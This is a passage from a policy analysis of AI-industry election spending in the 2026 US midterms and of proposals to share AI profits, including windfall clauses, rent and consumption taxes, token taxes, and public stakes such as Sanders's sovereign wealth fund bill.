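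Published totals for this spending range from about $50 million to over $500 million, mainly because some count gifts to committees while others count what committees spent on races, and some include crypto. In the tracker *Tech Influence Watch*, White warns against adding such figures together, since the same dollar can be counted once when a donor gives it and again when a super PAC spends it. The table also uses figures from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

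| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $527m | Political gifts from crypto and AI companies and people connected with them | White |
| $250m | Both industries' super PAC spending on the midterms | White |
| Over $180m | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to AI super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $140m | What Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised | Axios |
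| $79m | AI super PACs' spending on races for 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
| $50.7m | The two main AI networks' spending in primaries | Sledge |

Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves $80 million for AI and agrees with Stan's figure.

### New York's 12th District

The two networks spent more on one Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, in which Bores was a candidate, than on any other race. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. City & State (2026) puts the support at about $18 million by including a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. In June Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

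This was Leading the Future's best-known success, but it is hard to say how much its money contributed. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting him, as Gothamist reports. Adding that to the $8.1 million makes the two sides' spending about equal. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores, the industry's best-known opponent, lost to someone who agreed with him on much of the subject. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

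Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries in Texas, where three candidates it backed won nominations (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Its Republican arm spent only about $747,000 on advertising for one of them, Chris Gober, but that was nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. Money probably matters more in contests like this, where few people vote and most don't know the candidates.

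By late June the network that wanted stricter AI rules had outspent the one that wanted lighter rules. Fortune (2026) cites a count showing that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million. At least for election spending, an advocate of AI regulation quoted by Project On Government Oversight was wrong to say in October that all the money was against regulation. But the best-known donors on both sides had a stake in AI companies, and voters without one had no comparable fund.

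### November 2026

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. People who study campaign finance told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

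The candidate they spent the most on in a competitive race lost. By Stan's count, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. White counts nearly $4.1 million across her primary runoff and the general election. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had called her "Data Center Darline."

Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. They seem to have lost more because of their party than because of AI. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates that 44% of all outside money in the general election backed winners. For the main super PACs supporting Republicans in the House and the Senate, the figure was 3% or 4%.

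Public First's record was mixed too. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It had also spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican win his primary, but he then lost in a district that the state had redrawn to favour his party.

### What a lost election leaves open

The results show that AI money could not reliably determine who sat in Congress. They reveal less about what members will now propose, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no trace in election spending or voting records. The winners of safe seats may also remember who supported them. Researchers would learn more about the effect of the 2026 money from the bills introduced in 2027 than from the vote counts.

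So far there is little sign that the threat has kept AI off the agenda. Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. The threat has also become less believable. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, and he won. White argues that much of the groups' leverage came from fear, which lawmakers now have less reason to feel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

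### Safety rules or the division of profits?

Very little of this effort was openly about who gets the money from AI. Leading the Future campaigned against state regulation, and Public First campaigned for safeguards. The subjects lobbyists reported working on included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards for Anthropic, and copyright, infrastructure and privacy for OpenAI. These reports don't give enough detail to calculate what share of the spending concerned taxes, competition or ownership.

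*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that competition law did come up in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that developers could discuss safety with each other. Such an exemption might make AI safer, but it would also let competitors discuss how fast to release products, which could affect prices.

Rules can affect profits even when they seem to be about something else. Copyright law determines whether developers must pay writers for training data, and export controls determine where Nvidia can sell chips. Strict safety rules might cost small developers proportionately more than large ones, so even a sincere campaign for them could help the leading companies keep rivals out. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act limited this risk by covering only the largest developers.

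The largest recent tax gain came through ordinary business lobbying and did not require an AI super PAC. The Senate removed the ban on state AI rules from the 2025 budget bill, but the final law still let companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research. Businesses in many industries had asked for these deductions, which saved the companies building data centres billions of dollars in tax, at least for the first few years.

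At least one candidate whom the industry attacked has proposed sharing AI profits. In April 2026 Bores published a plan for an "AI dividend", a payment to Americans that would start if AI displaced many workers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that he would pay for it with a tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to tax breaks that reward replacing workers. Super PACs were already spending heavily against him in February, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026), so the dividend cannot be why they chose him, and the RAISE Act is a much more likely reason.

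Abdul El-Sayed went further while running for the Senate in Michigan. The New Republic describes his platform as public ownership of AI combined with public control over how it is run. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on his Republican opponent, and El-Sayed won. Fortune (2026) reports that several House Democrats proposed a tax on large AI companies that would rise with unemployment. The companies have not yet had to fight such a bill when it had a chance of passing, so they may have shown restraint on taxes only because nothing has threatened them.

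### Backlash as a limit

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political spending, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they paid for while the public's concerns receive less attention. The veto of SB 1047, the softer RAISE Act and the return of chip sales to China fit that view, but the 99–1 vote and the 2026 elections do not. The center's report also treats AI donors as one small group trying to elect candidates who share their preferences, although Leading the Future and the Anthropic-backed Public First spent on opposite sides in the New York primary. AI companies divided over regulation might still unite against a tax on all of them.

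Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that unless AI provokes a pushback, it will do more damage in the United States than it would have done in the 1950s, because wealth and political influence are now so concentrated. There has been a pushback. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them, and in November voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win control of Congress.

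That anger has already limited what AI money can buy, but most of it concerns electricity bills, water and noise. Turning away a data centre doesn't give a town any of Nvidia's profit. If enough towns refuse, computing power will stay scarce, and the companies that already own data centres could charge more for it. Voters who dislike an industry also don't necessarily want to tax its owners. California voted on a one-off wealth tax on billionaires, many of whom made their money in technology. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the tax was behind on the day after the election, while billionaires' candidates were losing across the country.

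## 2020–2026: plans to share AI wealth and what became of them

People in and around the AI industry were drafting ways to share its profits years before Californians voted on taxing billionaires. The first plans relied on companies making a promise early and keeping it once they were rich. By 2026 a socialist senator, a Republican president and the heads of two leading AI developers had all spoken in favour of giving the public some of the gains, though they had very different amounts in mind.

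### Promises made before the money arrived

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any enormous profit. They measured profit as a share of world output, so an ordinary successful company would owe nothing. For example, a clause might take 1% of yearly profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so the first band starts at $120 billion. Nvidia, which is earning $261 billion a year at its latest rate, would owe $1.4 billion.

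A company gives up little by making such a promise while the windfall still looks unlikely, and a court could enforce the promise later. But signing is voluntary, and no leading AI company appears to have signed.

Sam Altman of OpenAI instead proposed a law in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). The essay did not commit OpenAI or anyone else to act. Under the proposal, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value into a national fund each year, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Altman thought every American adult could be receiving about $13,500 a year within a decade. Companies without profits could still pay in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 40% of each company after 20 years.

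OpenAI's cap on investors' profits bound the company for a while. When the charity that ran OpenAI set up a business in 2019 to raise money, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the charity. The cap was in the investors' contracts, but the people who could enforce it could also renegotiate it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would grow to more than 600 times within ten years.

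In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap altogether, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In its place, the charity received the 26% stake described earlier, in ordinary shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. To see what the charity gave up, suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap, and the charity received only what was left after they took their $1 trillion.

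| Total the company ever pays out | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity now does better than it would have under the cap, unless AI makes its owners richer than any company has ever made anyone, which is the case the cap was meant for. SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its money conditional on the restructuring. OpenAI thus dropped the promised cap as soon as keeping it would have cost the company money, years before any investor came near the limit.

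### How to tax a rent without losing the investment

A government can tax a company without its consent, but it wants the company to keep investing. A tax on rent alone, meaning profit above the normal return, would allow that, but rent is hard to distinguish from the normal return. In theory, a cash-flow tax solves this problem by letting companies deduct all their investment immediately but not their interest, so that only rent is taxed.

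Suppose the tax rate is 50% and investors require 10% a year. A company spends $100 on a machine and immediately saves $50 in tax, so it has put in $50 of its own. If the machine brings in $110 a year later, the company pays $55 in tax and keeps $55, a 10% return. The government has also put in $50 and received $55, so it has earned only a normal return. If the machine brings in $300, the government gets $150 for its $50, so like a silent partner it has paid half the cost and received half the rent.

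The difficulty is with projects that fail. Suppose four start-ups each spend $100, three fail, and the fourth earns $440. Together they have spent $400 and earned $440, a normal return with no rent. If the government taxes earnings at 50% and refunds half of everyone's costs, the investors put in $200 and keep $220, so they are willing to invest. If it gives no refunds and lets the winner deduct only its own $100, the winner pays $170 in tax and keeps $270. The investors have lost $130 and won't invest again. Few politicians would want to pay refunds to failed AI companies, and Korinek and Lockwood accept that treating gains and losses alike is hard in practice.

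American law now has half of such a tax. The 2025 budget law lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately, but they can generally also deduct the interest on money borrowed to buy it. Korinek and Lockwood note that this combination can make the tax rate on a debt-financed investment negative, so the government subsidises data centres that would have earned a normal return anyway.

If a government can't separate rent from the normal return and can't rely on other taxes, they would still have it tax both together, at a higher rate when rent is a larger share of the total. That seems sensible for AI, because Nvidia's profit probably contains a lot of rent, while a new data centre's may contain none.

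### Taxing what people spend

Wages currently provide most tax revenue, and there is a limit to how much a government can take from them before people work less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the capital share and *ε* measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 50% of output when capital gets a third of income, but under 10% when capital gets nine tenths.

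They would therefore shift towards taxing consumption, because people pay a consumption tax whether their money comes from wages, rents or an old fortune. A steady 25% tax on spending is equivalent to taking 20% of everyone's wages and existing wealth. Someone with $1 million can buy $800,000 of goods. If she waits until her money has doubled, she can buy $1.6 million of goods, so the tax doesn't discourage her from saving. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, but sending everyone an equal payment from the revenue would make up for this.

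Consumption taxes are much less effective on owners who hardly spend anything. A billionaire with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year would pay $25 million, or 0.025% of the fortune. Korinek and Lockwood recognise this and would tax capital itself, at about 4% a year in their simplest model, in a distant future where AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. But owners can use their fortunes to fund lobbyists and super PACs long before then, and a consumption tax does not reduce that power.

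They use the same reasoning to decide where to tax AI. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, does little harm when consumers pay it. If businesses pay it too, it raises the cost of everything they make with AI and discourages them from using AI even where it saves resources.

The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks this would be a smaller change than it sounds. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft, he points out that most rich countries already tax consumption heavily, and that American tax breaks for saving have a similar effect. He worries more about people who lose their careers, and would rather subsidise work that gives them a purpose than pay everyone a basic income. He also defends taxing capital, even if that reduces investment somewhat, because people may not accept an economic system that taxes its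 biggest winners lightly. Standard models leave out this benefit of taxes that voters think are fair.

### Profits, tokens and who ends up paying

An ordinary tax on profits is the wrong tool if the aim is to slow automation rather than share its proceeds. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that sell to one another's workers. Suppose ten firms can each save $20 by automating a job, but each worker who is laid off then spends $25 less, spread evenly across all ten. A firm that automates alone loses $2.50 in sales, for a net gain of $17.50. If all ten automate one job each, every firm loses $25 in sales and ends up $5 worse off.

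A 50% profit tax reduces the firm's gain from $17.50 to $8.75, but the firm still gains, so it automates as much as before. A tax of $22.50 on each automated job, equal to the sales lost by the other nine firms, would stop it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax of this kind fully solves the problem. In their model, this holds even if owners spend some of their extra profit in the same market, but the problem disappears if displaced workers find new jobs that pay as well as the old ones. Whether or not workers find such jobs, a profit tax raises revenue without changing what firms do, which is what Korinek and Lockwood were looking for in a tax.

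A token tax would raise less revenue if AI services became a smaller share of the economy. A 20% tax on those services raises 2% of output when they make up a tenth of the economy, but only 0.2% when they make up a hundredth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a dozen or so policies in an economy where AI can do every essential task. Software becomes abundant because it is easy to copy, while the hardware that runs it stays scarce, so income flows to the owners of chips and robots. A token tax paid out equally to everyone therefore reduces inequality at first but has no effect on it in the long run. Taxing the hardware, or giving people a share of it, continues to reduce inequality.

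This assumes that competition makes AI services cheap. If one company kept control of the best models and charged high prices, as in Wossnig's simulation, AI services could remain a large part of the economy and a token tax would raise plenty of revenue. Growiec and colleagues leave market power out on purpose. Their result is a reason not to rely on a token tax alone to fund a permanent payment, though it doesn't rule out such a tax.

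Trammell and Patel's remedy was a worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of it. If savers insist on earning 4% a year after tax, a 20% tax means machines have to earn 5% before tax. People stop building machines that would earn less than that, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. A global agreement would stop owners from avoiding the tax by moving their money abroad, but they could still choose to save less.

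Suppose an economy produces $100, workers get two thirds of it, and machines lose 5% of their value a year. Under the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, Albrecht's tax eventually lowers total wages by about $3.40 and raises about $3.20. Workers as a group would be slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue, though dividing it equally would still help the lowest paid. The objection is therefore serious for a tax on normal returns. It doesn't apply to a tax on rents, because owners would collect those anyway, and it weakens as wages shrink as a share of the economy, because workers then have less to lose.

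### Buying in early

A government could avoid some of these problems by owning shares. A surprise one-off tax on existing wealth would do little harm to investment, because the machines are already there. But investors who have seen it once will expect it again and may regard it as confiscation. Korinek and Lockwood therefore like the idea of the government acquiring shares early through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to the state or its citizens. They see it mainly as insurance, because if AI replaces workers, the shares become valuable just as tax revenue shrinks. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but wages and the taxes on them hold up.

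How much wealth a public fund can share out depends on the price it pays for stock. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion before it had earned a steady profit, so a fund that bought its shares then would have paid existing owners in advance for the rents they hoped to collect. Buying at the market price insures the public, but it shares out little of the wealth that investors already expect. Sharing that wealth requires companies to give shares away or a government to take them.

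Wide ownership might also affect how much a country gains from automation. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, automation lowers total consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership and raises it in one with broader ownership. The two scenarios also differ in productivity, retraining and how quickly machines become obsolete, so ownership may explain only part of the gap.

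People can also sell the stakes they are given. Growiec and colleagues say that individual stakes must not be transferable, or the benefit will collapse. In the 1990s, for example, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people quickly sold theirs for very little.

### A twentieth or a half

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, published a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a public fund for free, halving every existing owner's stake. Companies such as Amazon would first have to split off their AI businesses. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who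 could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit.

Altman's offer is much smaller. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a plan to donate between 1% and 5% of the company, and says OpenAI had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman wanted other leading developers to give 5% too.

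President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes in AI companies without naming a size. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him saying that the public could become "a partner". eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials have considered putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

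Anthropic has supported the principle, and Sanders's bill quotes the company in favour of a sovereign wealth fund. Dario Amodei wrote in June that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. He also suggested giving everyone a capital account. But Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part in Trump's plan.

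The sums per person are smaller than the headlines suggest. The United States has about 340 million residents. For a company worth $1 trillion whose shares return 4% a year:

| Public stake | Value | Yearly return | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | $2 billion | About $6 |
| 50% | $500 billion | $20 billion | About $59 |

Paying everyone $1,000 a year at that return would take a fund of $8.5 trillion. For 5% stakes to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth $170 trillion, well above the world's yearly output. Altman's offer would give most households only a token payment unless AI companies became many times larger than they are.

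Senator Bernie Sanders promises about $1,000 a person at first. His office values the fund at $7 trillion, and the bill allows a payout of 5% a year, which comes to roughly that amount. But the fund may not have enough cash, because it could not sell its shares and would have to rely on dividends. Large American companies typically pay little more than 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At 1%, the fund would collect about $200 a person. Roll Call reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

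The bill would also apply to future companies, which would owe half their shares once their receipts passed $200 million. Their investors would know from the start that they would keep only half of a success. If they needed $100 back to justify the risk, they would now have to expect the investment to return $200. For these companies, the bill would be the kind of tax on normal returns that Korinek and Lockwood warn about. It would also give small firms a strong reason to stay just under the threshold.

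Companies or their shareholders may also challenge the transfer in court as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which doesn't specify the grounds. One likely argument is that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property. Another is that direct taxes must be divided among the states by population, the rule that led the Supreme Court to strike down the income tax of 1894. The bill calls its levy an excise tax, presumably to avoid that rule. A voluntary gift avoids both problems.

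### What Norway and Alaska did with oil

Sanders points to Alaska as a precedent, and Norway is the other obvious one. Its oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The tax that fills the fund matters more than the fund itself, though it gets less attention. Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits, and they still drill there. Since 2022 most of that has come through a cash-flow tax with immediate deductions and refunds for losses, very close to the one in the $100 example. Norway introduced its special oil tax in 1975, after prices had soared, so a determined government can tax a rent that owners have already begun to collect.

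Norway's government can spend the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, on public services, but it doesn't send citizens cheques. The fund invests only abroad and holds small stakes in thousands of companies, including about 1.3% of Nvidia in 2025. The Norwegian public therefore already owns shares in AI companies, bought on the open market with money from taxing oil and gas.

Alaska sends its residents cheques from a state fund. The state's constitution requires at least a quarter of its mineral royalties to go into the fund, which held over $89 billion according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in a 2018 study that the payments had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

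The cheque has proved easy to cut, falling from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. The governor vetoed half the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could set the amount annually, like any other spending. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, so a larger dividend leaves less money for schools and police. Sanders's bill has the same weakness, because Congress would have to approve each year's payout.

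Oil also differs from AI in ways that help the state. Norway and Alaska owned the oil before any company pumped it, and a company can't take an oil field with it when it leaves. For similar reasons, Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, calls an AI fund an attempt to fit a square peg into a round hole. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because models learned from writing, art and code that the public produced. That is a decent moral argument for a share of the profits, but it gives the government no control over whether companies build the next data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

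### When the regulator owns the company

If the government owned half of the firm with the only translation machine, it would collect $29.50 a contract while the price stayed at $99. If competition cut the price to $40, buyers would save $59 a contract, but the government would collect nothing. A government shareholder can profit from the market power that a competition authority is supposed to break up. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) similarly points out that a government with shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them grow.

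The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits because it taxes them. If a safety rule cut a company's yearly profit by $10 billion, the Treasury could lose $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Altman's proposed 5% stake would add about $0.4 billion to that loss, and Sanders's 50% stake would add almost $4 billion. On size alone, Altman's proposal would therefore increase the government's incentive to protect profits by about a fifth, whereas Sanders's would nearly triple it.

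But every profitable company pays tax, so the Treasury has little reason to favour one over another. If it held shares in OpenAI and two rivals, it would lose money when a fourth company took their customers. *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that a government shareholder would therefore protect incumbents and the well-connected. This objection applies more to the small, selective stakes that Trump and Altman discuss than to a law that takes half of every company.

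Some evidence supports the worry. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) that publicly owned American power plants and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. Those were mostly local bodies that governments owned outright, so a minority stake could have a much weaker effect. Recent federal practice adds to the worry. The government has put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* describes federal departments promising to use state power to make their investments more valuable.

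Sanders's bill tries to deal with this by banning bailouts from the fund, making the commission publish its votes, and forbidding it to coordinate companies that compete with one another. No more than four of the seven commissioners may belong to the same party. These rules are useful, but under them the commission must protect fair competition among companies while relying on their profits to pay the public. Norway handles the problem more cleanly by taxing oil at home and investing its savings abroad, so its fund gains nothing when the government goes easy on a Norwegian company.

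### Plans in other countries

South Korea debated a citizens' dividend in 2026, when its two big memory makers were earning record profits. The government could fund one from corporate tax, without taking any shares. At a tax rate of 24%, SK Hynix's 2025 operating profit of 47 trillion won would yield about 11 trillion won before deductions, or roughly $150 for each South Korean. That is 25 times what an American would get from 5% of a $1 trillion company, because the profit is large, the population is small and the tax already exists. But memory profits can vanish, as they did in 2023, so the government would need a fund to smooth the payments, or people would have to accept years without a dividend.

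Other governments have invested in AI for reasons besides sharing wealth. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund, about £7 per resident, mainly to back domestic start-ups and depend less on foreign technology. The Congressional Research Service describes more than a decade of Chinese state investment in AI firms, often in exchange for a say in their decisions. Citizens receive money from state-owned stakes only if the state chooses to distribute it.

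### Who wanted what, and where it stood in December 2026

OpenAI is the clearest case of an AI company lobbying for public ownership, since it spent over a year taking the idea to the White House. Its motives are open to question. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that Altman may want friends in government or federal contracts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks AI developers may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A 5% stake would be little to give up for such protection, particularly if it made a transfer of 50% less likely. None of this proves the offer is insincere, and the public would own the shares regardless of the motive.

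There is less evidence about who has fought Sanders's bill. No public record shows how much any company has spent against it, and opponents had little need to spend anything while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders told reporters that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections made it harder to negotiate with them.

| Plan | Who would have to agree | Position in December 2026 |
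|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% transfer | Congress and the president, or two thirds of Congress | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January |
| Altman's 5% donation | Each company | No completed donation reported |
| Trump's voluntary stakes | Each company and the White House | No terms public by July, and no deal reported since |

Any senator can reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. It would still have to get past a Senate filibuster and a president who prefers voluntary deals. The companies would also have a reason to fight it that they didn't have in 2026.
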